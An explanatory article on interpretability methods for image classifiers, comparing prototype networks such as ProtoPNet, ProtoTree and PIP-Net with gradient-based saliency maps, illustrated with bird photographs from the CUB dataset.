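# Prototype networks and saliency maps as explanations of neural network decisions

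## Two ways to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird or models of car. Most are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Inspecting these weights does not tell a person why a picture received its label. Researchers have tried to explain these decisions in two main ways. A saliency map is a picture that scores each pixel or region of the input by its supposed importance to the output, and a separate procedure computes it for an existing network. A prototype network computes its class scores from similarities to stored vectors, called prototypes, which are shown to people as pieces of training images. These comparisons serve as the explanation.

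*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated ProtoPNet, the prototype network from which most later designs descend, on test images that included a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The photograph comes from CUB-200-2011, or CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, most with 60 photographs each. According to *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the pictures through Flickr and had several online workers check each one. Workers also drew a box around every bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, many of them about the colour or pattern of a part. All the birds share the same basic parts, and even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some sparrows apart, so a classifier has to pick up small local differences of a kind that a person could in principle check. Caltech,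 which hosts the dataset, warns that it overlaps with ImageNet, the much larger collection on which researchers usually pretrain their networks. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs, which could affect any accuracy figure on CUB.

### From pixels to a species

The woodpecker photograph, resized for the network, is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A stack of layers called the feature extractor, or backbone, turns them into a much coarser grid. Each layer slides a small window across the grid it receives, computes weighted sums of the numbers inside the window and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Some layers move the window more than one step at a time, which shrinks the grid. In Chen and colleagues' bird networks, the final grid is 7 by 7, and each of its 49 cells holds a vector of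 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called a latent patch. Each cell lines up with a square of the photograph about 32 pixels wide, so some latent patches sit over the woodpecker's head and others over its wing.

An ordinary classifier then condenses the grid, commonly by averaging the latent patches into a single vector, and takes a weighted sum of that vector's entries for each class. The result is one raw score per class, the logit, and so 200 logits for CUB. A function called softmax turns the logits v₁, v₂, … into probabilities:

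p_k = exp(v_k) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for red-bellied woodpecker exceeds the logit for another species by 2, the network considers red-bellied woodpecker e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other species.

These last steps are easy to follow, but the features they take as input can be harder to interpret. Engineers once designed image features by hand, from edges and colour patterns. Deep networks instead learn a hierarchy of feature extractors from the raw pixels, as Carloni (2025) recounts in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*. The hand-designed features were readable but weak. Using colour histograms and a standard hand-designed descriptor, Wah and colleagues classified 17.3% of the images correctly, even with the true positions of the birds' parts supplied. The ordinary networks that Chen and colleagues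 trained for comparison, on photographs cropped to the bird, scored between 74.6% and 82.3% using features that nobody had designed or named.

A single number in a latent patch may not represent anything a person would recognise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, start from the general point that a network's concepts need not line up with its individual neurons, the units that compute such numbers. But they also found that, in language models, neurons describe the computation as sparsely as the special decompositions researchers had built to replace them. The obstacle may therefore be smaller than it long seemed, at least for text, though this result may not carry over to a bird classifier.

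Location is a difficulty of its own. The receptive field of a latent patch is the part of the input image that can influence it, and it is far larger than the 32-pixel square. If layer l has a window of width k_l and moves it in steps of s_l, the width of the receptive field is

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s₁s₂…s_(l−1)

as Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Two layers with three-pixel windows, the lower one moving in steps of two, already give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels. For VGG-16, a network from 2014, the sum comes to 212 pixels, almost the full width of the woodpecker photograph. For ResNet-152, from 2015, it comes to 1,507. Chen and colleagues used both as feature extractors.

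Pixels within the receptive field do not affect the output equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They proved for simplified networks that this influence falls away from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve, because central pixels reach the output by many more paths than pixels near the edge. The full receptive field widens in proportion to the number of layers, but the region with appreciable influence widens only with the square root of that number. The latent patch over the woodpecker's head therefore probably depends mostly on the head, but it can also carry information about the wing or the background, and the grid does not show how much.

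### What an explanation can get wrong

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model and plays no part in the model's decision. Saliency maps are post hoc explanations, so a classifier gives the woodpecker photograph the same logits whether or not a map is computed. In a prototype network, by contrast, the similarity to a stored woodpecker head is one of the terms that add up to the logit, so removing it changes the logit.

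Post hoc explanations can use similar past cases as well as heat maps. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) surveyed what they call twin systems, in which a neural network makes a prediction and a second program uses feature weights extracted from the network to find similar past cases to show beside it. In their example, an estimated house price appears with comparable houses and their prices. They found 21 distinct systems of this kind among 1,102 search results, the earliest from 1999. A twin for the bird classifier would show photographs of other woodpeckers. Its output could look much like a prototype network's, but the photographs would have played no part in the decision.

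*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that helps show why this matters. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed, and plausible to the degree that it seems convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. To adapt one of the paper's examples to birds, suppose someone trains a text generator on reasons written by birdwatchers and attaches it to the classifier. For the woodpecker, it produces a sentence about a red crown and a barred back, which any birdwatcher would accept. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the generator learned from people's reasons and has no access to what the classifier computed. It could write the same sentence if the classifier had relied entirely on the background.

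Conversely, a faithful explanation can look wrong because the classifier's grounds for its decision were bad. If the classifier relied on the background, for example, a faithful explanation would point there. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns that describing how a model decided differs from giving the correct argument for the answer.

People can also work better with an explanation that does not reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would rightly rely on the model more in those cases. Their results would improve, even though the highlighting is designed to be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human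 judgement cannot test faithfulness. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Classifying by comparison with known cases

The idea behind prototype networks is older than deep learning. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, handles a new problem by retrieving similar past ones and reusing their solutions, adapting them where they do not fit. Part of its appeal is that people seem to work this way. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, cite studies of skilled decision makers in the fire service, who match a new situation to typical cases in which a known action usually succeeds. The method depends on how similarity is defined, and researchers have defined it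 in quite different ways over the years.

Nearest-neighbour classification is the simplest version. The program stores every training example, finds the one closest to the new input and copies its label. That example also serves as the explanation. Cover and Hart analysed the rule's theoretical properties in 1967. For photographs, distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, since two pictures of the same woodpecker facing in opposite directions differ at almost every pixel. Anyone who wants to understand the whole classifier also has to look through the entire training set.

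*Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) aims to shorten that list. The method draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype, then looks for a small set of balls that covers as many examples of each prototype's own class as possible and few examples of other classes. Finding an exact solution is impractical for large datasets, so the preferred algorithm adds the prototype that most improves the set at each step. On 7,291 handwritten digits from American postcodes, it kept 7 of the 1,005 ones but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, because handwritten zeros vary much more than ones. The prototypes misclassified 2.49% of test digits, compared with 3.09% for nearest neighbours on the full set.

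But that lowest error needed 3,372 prototypes, nearly half the training set, and 2,914 of them covered no new example except themselves. Cutting the list to a readable length made the classifier less accurate. The result also depended on a distance measure that ignores the thickness and slant of strokes. Specialists had built it for digits, and nobody had a similar measure for birds.

The Bayesian Case Model, a statistical model for sorting data into groups, describes each group by one real example and the few features that matter in it. When applied to recipes, it represented one group by a "Generic Chili Recipe" and marked beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients. Kim and colleagues asked 24 people to assign recipes to groups. Participants got 85.9% right when they saw the ingredients of each group's prototype and 71.3% when they saw the top ingredients from a standard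 method without prototypes. They took about as long either way and expressed no significant preference, so they apparently did not notice that they were doing better with prototypes. The study showed the prototypes without marking their important features, so it supports using real examples but did not test whether the marking helps. It also tested whether people understood groups in a dataset, which is a different task from understanding a classifier's decision about one photograph.

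Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, moved the comparison inside a neural network. Their worry about post hoc methods was that one can easily produce several conflicting yet convincing explanations of the same classification, none of them the real reason. In their design an encoder compresses a handwritten digit of 784 pixels into 40 numbers. A prototype layer stores 15 vectors of the same length and computes the squared distance from the encoded digit to each, and weighted sums of those distances give the logits. Because nobody can look at 40 numbers and see a digit, a decoder learns to turn such vectors back into pictures. Training minimises

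L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

where E penalises misclassification, R poor reconstruction by the decoder, R₁ prototypes that lie far from every training example, and R₂ training examples that lie far from every prototype. Without R₁ the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images. (The "prototypical networks" of few-shot learning are something else: they represent a class by the average of a few examples, and the average need not look like anything.)

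The prototype layer barely reduced accuracy. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, against 99.24% for a version with an ordinary layer. On computer-drawn cars the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. However, one prototype that the decoder drew as a 2 was weighted more towards 7 and 8 than towards 2, so its picture alone was a poor guide to its role. A more fundamental problem was that the network measured similarity as closeness in a space that the encoder had learned. Li and colleagues credit this flexible space for the method's accuracy, but it also meant that a reader could not understand the measure of similarity itself.

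The decoder limited the approach to simple pictures. Chen and colleagues report that it fails to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs, so a user could not see what the network had compared the woodpecker with. Each prototype also represented a whole image, so an explanation could not show that the head matched but the wing did not. ProtoPNet drops the decoder and ties each prototype to a piece of a real training photograph.

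Chen and colleagues hold that saliency maps and other post hoc pictures do not explain how a network reaches its decisions, whereas the comparisons in a prototype network are part of the decision. Their co-author Cynthia Rudin has argued more generally for models that are interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it, and that the tests should be the same as those used for post hoc methods.

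## How a prototype network reaches a decision

ProtoPNet adds a prototype layer between the feature extractor and the weighted sum that produces the logits. For the bird photographs, Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species ten prototypes, so the layer stores 2,000 vectors, each as long as a latent patch. The network compares every prototype with all 49 latent patches of a photograph and keeps each prototype's best score. The logits depend only on these 2,000 scores, and a person can follow this part of the calculation by hand.

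### From distance to logit

To compare a latent patch z with a prototype p, the network subtracts one from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives the squared distance d² = Σ_i (z_i − p_i)², which the network converts into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.02 scores log(1.02 / 0.0201), or about 3.93, a squared distance of 0.3 scores log(1.3 / 0.3001), or about 1.47, and a squared distance of 10 scores about 0.1. The middle two scores are realistic. In a diagram of the design, Chen and colleagues show a clay-coloured sparrow scoring 3.954 against a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

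The distances behind these scores are tiny. The last layer of the feature extractor confines every entry of a latent patch to the range from 0 to 1. If the patch has 128 entries, a squared distance of 0.02 means that the entries typically differ by about 0.013, and 0.3 means that they differ by about 0.05. Increasing the squared distance from 0.02 to 0.3 cuts the score by more than half. A reader can check the logarithm, but not whether the squared distance between two birds' heads should be 0.02 or 0.3, because that depends on everything the feature extractor has learned.

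Applying the formula to all 49 latent patches gives a similarity map, a 7 by 7 grid of scores for one prototype. The network keeps the highest score in the grid and discards the rest. A head therefore counts equally wherever it appears in the photograph, and a second matching patch adds nothing. If s_j is the best score for prototype j, the logit for species k is

v_k = Σ_j w_kj · s_j

where the weight w_kj sets how much prototype j counts for or against the species.

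For the photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show part of this sum for the correct species and for the similar red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total** | | | **32.736** |
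| Red-cockaded, first prototype | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second prototype | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third prototype | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | **16.886** |

The network labels the bird correctly. The head makes the largest single contribution, 7.669 points, but the label would be the same without it, since the red-bellied total would still be 25.067. Removing all three listed prototypes would lower the total to 15.807, just below the rival's. These three make up only a little over half of the original total, so an explanation that mentioned only the head and the wing would leave out a good deal.

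The red-cockaded woodpecker scores almost 17 points although none of its listed prototypes matches well. The similarity formula never gives a negative score, so many weak matches add up. Softmax depends on the gap between the totals, which is 15.85 here and makes the first species about 7.6 million times as probable as the second. This ratio is not a realistic estimate of the chance of error, since the single ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues trained on cropped photographs misclassified about 20% to 24% of the test birds.

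### How training shapes the prototypes

The prototypes start as random vectors. Training uses each photograph's species label and a box around the bird for cropping, but no labels for body parts. People name prototypes "head" or "wing" afterwards. Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues allow for repeating them.

In the first stage, the feature extractor and the prototypes learn together while the final weights stay fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If a patch in a photograph of a cardinal scores 4 against another species' prototype, the match adds 4 to that species' logit and subtracts 2 from the cardinal logit. The final weights cannot adjust to compensate, so the feature extractor has to learn to keep the cardinal's patches away from that prototype.

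Training in this stage minimises the ordinary penalty for misclassification plus two further costs:

Cluster cost = average over photographs of (smallest d² to any prototype of the same species)

Separation cost = −average over photographs of (smallest d² to any prototype of another species)

The "smallest d²" is the minimum over all the photograph's latent patches as well as over the prototypes. Lowering the cluster cost brings at least one patch of each photograph close to a prototype of its own species. Lowering the separation cost, which has a minus sign, pushes the nearest prototype of any other species further away. Together, the two costs penalise a prototype for a feature that several species share, and so favour features that are distinctive of one species.

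One good match per photograph satisfies ProtoPNet's cluster cost, so a prototype could lie far from every real patch without raising that cost. Li and colleagues penalised prototypes that lay far from every training example, but ProtoPNet has no such penalty.

In the second stage, projection, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of the same species. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, or about 30 per species, so each search covers roughly 1,470 patches. A prototype that may have corresponded to nothing in any photograph is now identical to a vector that the feature extractor computed from a known place in a known photograph. When the network then measures the distance from a new woodpecker's head to this prototype, it is comparing two patches of real photographs, as the feature extractor encodes them. If the first stage resumes, the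 feature extractor and the prototypes both change and no longer match, so projection has to be repeated.

The third stage adjusts only the final weights, keeping everything else fixed. It trains them to reduce misclassification, with a penalty on the size of each weight between a prototype and a species other than its own. The penalty drives the weights that began at −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want this because a negative weight lets the network argue by elimination, assigning a bird to one species because it lacks the features of another. With those weights near zero, nearly all the points come from positive matches, as in the woodpecker table. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one.

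### What the projection theorem guarantees

Overwriting 2,000 vectors could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for any photograph that the network classified correctly before projection. It rests on these assumptions:

- For each prototype, the photograph's nearest latent patch is the same before and after projection.
- Each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from that patch, and the prototypes of the correct species were already fairly close to the photograph's patches.
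- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others.

A number δ between 0 and 1 makes "a short way" exact. With δ = 0.5, for example, a prototype of the correct species may move at most 22% of its distance from the patch, and that distance may be at most 0.71. The limit for prototypes of other species is slightly stricter, at 18% of the distance minus a small constant. Under these conditions the correct logit can fall by at most

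Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no wrong logit can rise by more than Δ. If the top two logits were at least 2Δ apart before projection, the label therefore stays the same.

The bound is cautious, because small movements probably change the logits much less than it allows. With ten prototypes per species, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 for any δ, so the theorem applies only to photographs whose top two logits are at least 13.9 apart, and it may require a gap of up to 16.2. The woodpecker's totals in the finished network differ by 15.85, which is not enough for every δ. The assumption about weights is also an idealisation, because the theorem sets to 0 weights that begin training at −0.5 and that the third stage only brings close to zero. Finally, the theorem covers only the predicted labels, so projection can leave every prediction unchanged and still attach a prototype to a patch that a person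 would find uninformative.

### How a vector becomes a picture

A projected prototype is still a list of numbers, so to show it as an image, Chen and colleagues run its source photograph through the trained network and compute the similarity map between the prototype and all 49 latent patches. The highest score falls on the patch that became the prototype, where the distance is zero. They enlarge the 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 pixels, filling in values between the original scores. Then they crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the enlarged map's 95th percentile.

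The top 5% of the map is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. A single compact peak gives a crop somewhat larger than the 32-pixel square corresponding to a latent patch. If the map has high values in two separate places, the rectangle spans both. Enlarging the similarity map for a new photograph in the same way produces the heat map showing which part of the bird resembles the prototype.

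The network computes a similarity for each latent patch, not for each pixel. The enlarged map then assigns a similarity to every pixel, which makes it a kind of saliency map. This assumes that a latent patch mainly describes the pixels in the corresponding part of the image.

Chen and colleagues also looked at which training and test patches were nearest to particular prototypes. One prototype's nearest neighbours were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Chen and colleagues chose these examples, but they report that the pattern generally holds. The exceptions were prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of species. These prototypes usually showed background, and an automatic pruning step can remove them.

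### Fewer prototypes

Few people would read through 2,000 prototypes, and many of the prototypes are likely to repeat one another, since different species can have the same yellow breast or black wing. Two later designs cut the number to about 200 by letting species share prototypes.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaced the long sum with a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype. The network finds the latent patch nearest to that prototype, at distance d, and sends the photograph right, meaning "present", with probability exp(−d), and left otherwise. The probability of going right is 90% at a distance of 0.1 and 14% at a distance of 2. During training, every photograph goes down every branch in these proportions. The share that reaches each leaf is the product of the probabilities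 along its path. Each leaf holds a learned list of class probabilities, and the prediction is the average of these lists, weighted by the shares.

For CUB, the tree starts with nine levels, which means 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. After training, most leaves either assign almost all their probability to one species or spread it almost evenly over all 200. The evenly spread leaves don't help tell species apart, and removing them and their branches leaves about 202 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues then turn the soft tree into a hard one that follows a single path. Taking the path to the most probable leaf gives the same label as the full tree for 99.9% of test photographs. Going right whenever exp(−d) exceeds 0.5 (d below about 0.69) gives the same label for 98.7%. The explanation then has about eight steps on average and at most nine. On the path for a scarlet tanager, a red chest and a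 black wing are present, and a black stripe near the eye is absent.

ProtoTree needs projection only once, after training, whereas ProtoPNet repeats it every tenth pass through the data. On average, a ProtoTree prototype lay 0.002 from the nearest real patch, and projecting the prototypes left accuracy almost unchanged. This makes sense given the routing rule, because a prototype can send a photograph firmly to the right only if some patch lies very close to it. Training therefore moves prototypes towards real patches without a separate loss term.

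The tree also shows that some decisions rest on poor reasons. One prototype is a green leaf, which separates the gray catbird from the black tern, a bird that the training photographs usually show against sky or water. Nauta and colleagues treat this as a bias that the explanation correctly reveals. They also note that prototypes near the root are sometimes less clear than those further down, probably because each has to split a very mixed set of birds.

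A tree can also identify a species mainly by features that are missing. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that a bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings might be a sparrow, but might equally be many other species. Their design, ProtoPool, returns to adding up positive evidence. It shares 202 prototypes among the 200 species. Each species has ten slots, and each slot holds a probability for every prototype, initially about 0.005. During training, Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to these choices and gradually sharpens them until nearly all the probability in a slot rests on one prototype. An additional loss term discourages a species from filling two slots with the same prototype.

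The model has up to 2,000 slots but only 202 prototypes, so each prototype serves about ten species on average. The prothonotary warbler and the Wilson's warbler, for example, share several prototypes for yellow feathers and have separate ones for the features that distinguish them. Projection searches the photographs of every species that uses a prototype, so the picture it finds may show a different species from the one the prototype is supporting. Sharing reduces the number of prototypes but can produce odd explanations. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows a ProtoPool that matches the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow.

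ProtoPool also changes the score. Under ProtoPNet's rule, a prototype of plain sky can score highly in a photograph where nearly every patch is sky. Rymarczyk and colleagues subtract the average of the similarity map from its maximum, so a prototype scores well only if it matches one small area much better than the rest. In their example of a striped wing, the maximum is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, so the score is 5.58. The subtraction also lets training corrections pass back through every latent patch, rather than only the best-matching one as in ProtoPNet.

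### Prototypes for vision transformers

Many newer classifiers use a vision transformer as the feature extractor. It cuts the photograph into squares, turns each into a vector called a token, and repeatedly updates every token with information from all the others. The tokens then serve as the latent patches. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, a prototype network designed for vision transformers. Each of its prototypes consists of up to four sub-prototypes rather than one rigid rectangle, and the sub-prototypes together should cover one feature, such as a bird's feet.

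To score a photograph, ProtoViT first finds the sub-prototype and token that match best and removes both from the search. It then looks for the best remaining pair among tokens within one step of the last match, and continues until every sub-prototype has a token. This lets the matched area bend with the bird's pose while staying in one piece. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores their length. The prototype's score is the sum of its cosines. Training can drop a sub-prototype that does not fit with the others, and the network then scales up the sum to compensate. If three of the four remain, with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 2.4 × 4/3, or 3.2.

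Cosine similarity may also suit the original ProtoPNet. Moffett, Willard and colleagues found in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that replacing squared distance with this angle-based measure made the network much less sensitive to its training settings. Some of the difficulty of training these networks therefore seems to come from the choice of distance rather than from the use of prototypes.

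ProtoViT keeps projection, and its designers, Ma and colleagues, insist on it. ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer with prototypes, omitted projection because accuracy dropped after it. Ma and colleagues suspect that ProtoPFormer's prototypes were too far from any real patch, a case that the projection theorem does not cover. They think that showing the nearest training patches does not explain a network without projection, because even the nearest patch may be arbitrarily far from the vector that the network uses.

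ProtoViT prototypes can be drawn without an enlarged map because each token corresponds to a specific square of the photograph. The boxes therefore show exactly which tokens the network matched. But by the time the network matches a token, that token contains information from the whole photograph, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully solve this problem.

### Prototypes without projection

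A person who sees a single picture may not be able to tell whether the network matched a colour, a shape or a texture. *This Looks Like Those* introduces ProtoConcepts, a method that replaces the single point with a ball around a central vector. Outside the ball, a latent patch's score depends on its distance from the centre, as in ProtoPNet. All patches inside the ball get the same maximum score, so any training patch there can represent the prototype, and a person can look for what several of them have in common.

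During training, the cluster cost now draws several prototypes of the correct species towards each photograph instead of only the nearest, which helps to fill the balls. Another loss term keeps their radius small. The method skips projection because there is no single point to move. It also removes any ball that ends up with no training patches inside, since that ball has no picture. The number of prototypes left depends heavily on the starting radius. In a version built on ProtoPool's 202 prototypes, Ma and colleagues kept 61 with a starting radius of 4.0, 188 with 4.5 and all 202 with 5.0. A larger radius preserves more prototypes, but the balls can then contain patches that have little in common.

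A comparison of ProtoPNet and ProtoConcepts on the male ruby-throated hummingbird suggests why several pictures can help. The ProtoPNet picture includes the red throat, which birdwatchers use to tell males from females, so a reader would naturally take the throat to be the reason. The patches in the ProtoConcepts ball have red or grey throats, and the common element seems to be a grey head meeting a white breast. The two explanations come from separately trained networks, so the comparison does not prove that ProtoPNet ignored the red. But it does show how easily a reader can draw a conclusion from one picture that more pictures would have ruled out.

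PIP-Net moves further from the original design. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, store no prototype vectors at all. A latent patch in their network has 768 or 2,048 entries, depending on the feature extractor, and each position in that list, known as a channel, is a potential prototype. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) accordingly describes PIP-Net as having no separate prototype layer. A softmax across the channels makes the entries of each patch add up to 1, which pushes the patch to belong to one channel. For each channel the network then takes the highest value over all patches. The result is a presence score between 0 and 1, and the score for class k is

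o_k = Σ_c p_c · ω_ck

where p_c is the presence score of channel c and the weight ω_ck is never negative. If two channels have presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 2 and 1 for some species, they contribute 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 points. When none of the relevant channels responds, every class scores close to zero, and a user can take this as a sign that the photograph shows something unfamiliar.

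Nothing so far makes a channel correspond to something that a person would recognise. Nauta and colleagues give the example of clip-art scenes in which children are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog. A network trained on the assumption that all pictures of a class share prototypes may learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog. PIP-Net's training therefore begins without class labels. The network is given two altered versions of the same picture, for instance with different colours, and is trained to assign matching patches to the same channel. The loss for a pair of patches is the negative logarithm of the sum, over all channels, of the products of their entries. If both patches put all their weight on the same channel, the loss is 0. If both split it equally between the same two channels, the loss is 0.69 even though they agree, so training also favours assigning each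 patch to a single channel. Assigning every patch to the same channel would also give a loss of 0, and a second loss prevents this by requiring each channel to appear somewhere in every batch of pictures.

Training uses class labels only after this. It then adjusts the whole network and pushes unneeded weights to zero. The trained CUB network used about 495 of its 768 available channels. An average photograph activated about ten of them, four of which counted towards the predicted species.

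### Three meanings of "based on real examples"

Nauta and colleagues illustrate what a channel responds to by collecting the ten training patches with the highest scores for it. They add these pictures afterwards, and the patches do not enter PIP-Net's calculation, so exchanging them for ten others would not change any output. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of methods for explaining image models, describes the highest-scoring patches as becoming prototypes, which could wrongly suggest that the network uses them to calculate its output.

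In the network with a decoder, Li and colleagues pulled each prototype vector towards an encoded training example but never made the two identical. The decoder, a second network, then turned the prototype vector into a new picture, not a copy of a digit someone had written. They expected a continuous decoder to turn nearby vectors into similar pictures, so a prototype close to an encoded digit should look like that digit.

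Projection supports a stronger claim than either of these. In ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and ProtoViT, the vector used in the calculation is exactly the one a particular training patch produced. The displayed crop is still not used in the calculation, but replacing the patch behind it with a different one would change the scores. ProtoConcepts comes close to this without projection, because every patch shown for a ball receives the same score by design, even though the ball's centre need not match any real patch.

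Chen and colleagues had already objected to calling something a prototype merely because it activates part of a network most strongly. They argued that such examples play no role in the computation, so explanations built from them may be unfaithful. PIP-Net's pictures are examples of this kind. However, its presence scores cannot exceed 1, so a patch that scores close to 1 activates the channel almost as strongly as any patch could. This partly answers the worry that the nearest example may be far away, but other patches that look quite different may score just as high and fall outside the ten displayed. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes in its explanations that lack a clear concept. Projection would not necessarily help these users, because it fixes which patch the network compares the input with but does not show which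 property of that patch produced the match.

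## How saliency maps are computed and what they leave out

Most saliency maps explain the logit for one class, but researchers define a pixel's importance to that logit in several ways. Some methods measure how the logit responds to a tiny change in a pixel, some divide the logit among the pixels, and some hide part of the photograph and run the network again. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same network and photograph without either being wrong.

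### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier simple enough to need no explanation. If the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum of pixels, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one photograph x₀ it behaves roughly as if it did:

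S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

Here S_c is the logit for class c, and w is its gradient. The gradient's entry for a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes slightly. A colour pixel has three entries, and Simonyan and colleagues use the one with the largest absolute value. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, so a map is quick to make.

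To check the maps, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in an ImageNet competition. With five guesses per picture, the method failed on 46.4% of the test pictures, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from labelled boxes. The maps contain information about where the object is, but this does not establish that the network based its decision on the object.

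Raw gradient maps look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, consider the possibility that the dots are accurate and the network really does depend on isolated pixels. They think it more likely that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. When they changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, the label stayed the same but the gradient at a single pixel varied a great deal. Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph n times and average the resulting maps:

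SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

where M_c is the gradient map. The noise follows a Gaussian curve, and the best-looking maps came from a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Beyond about 50 copies there was little visible improvement.

Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare theirs with, so they judged which looked best by inspecting a random sample of 200 pictures. If the scattered dots had been accurate, averaging would have made the maps clearer but less faithful. The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates the share of noise that this adds to the maps at up to 12.62%.

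How a map is displayed affects what a reader sees. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can look black unless the software caps the largest values. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives sharper pictures, but the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. If black has the value 0, these methods can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network has correctly recognised it.

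### Dividing the score among the pixels

A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has only one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common nonlinear function in image networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad produces the same result unless its added noise is large enough to carry x below 1.

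Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, which for photographs is usually a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the change in each input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in f. With many inputs, the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

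The answer depends on the baseline. The same calculation gives 0 if it starts from 1.5 instead of 0, because f is flat from 1.5 to 2. If the baseline is a black image, every pure black pixel scores 0 because it does not change along the line. A bird's black wing could then get almost no credit, even if the network relied on it heavily.

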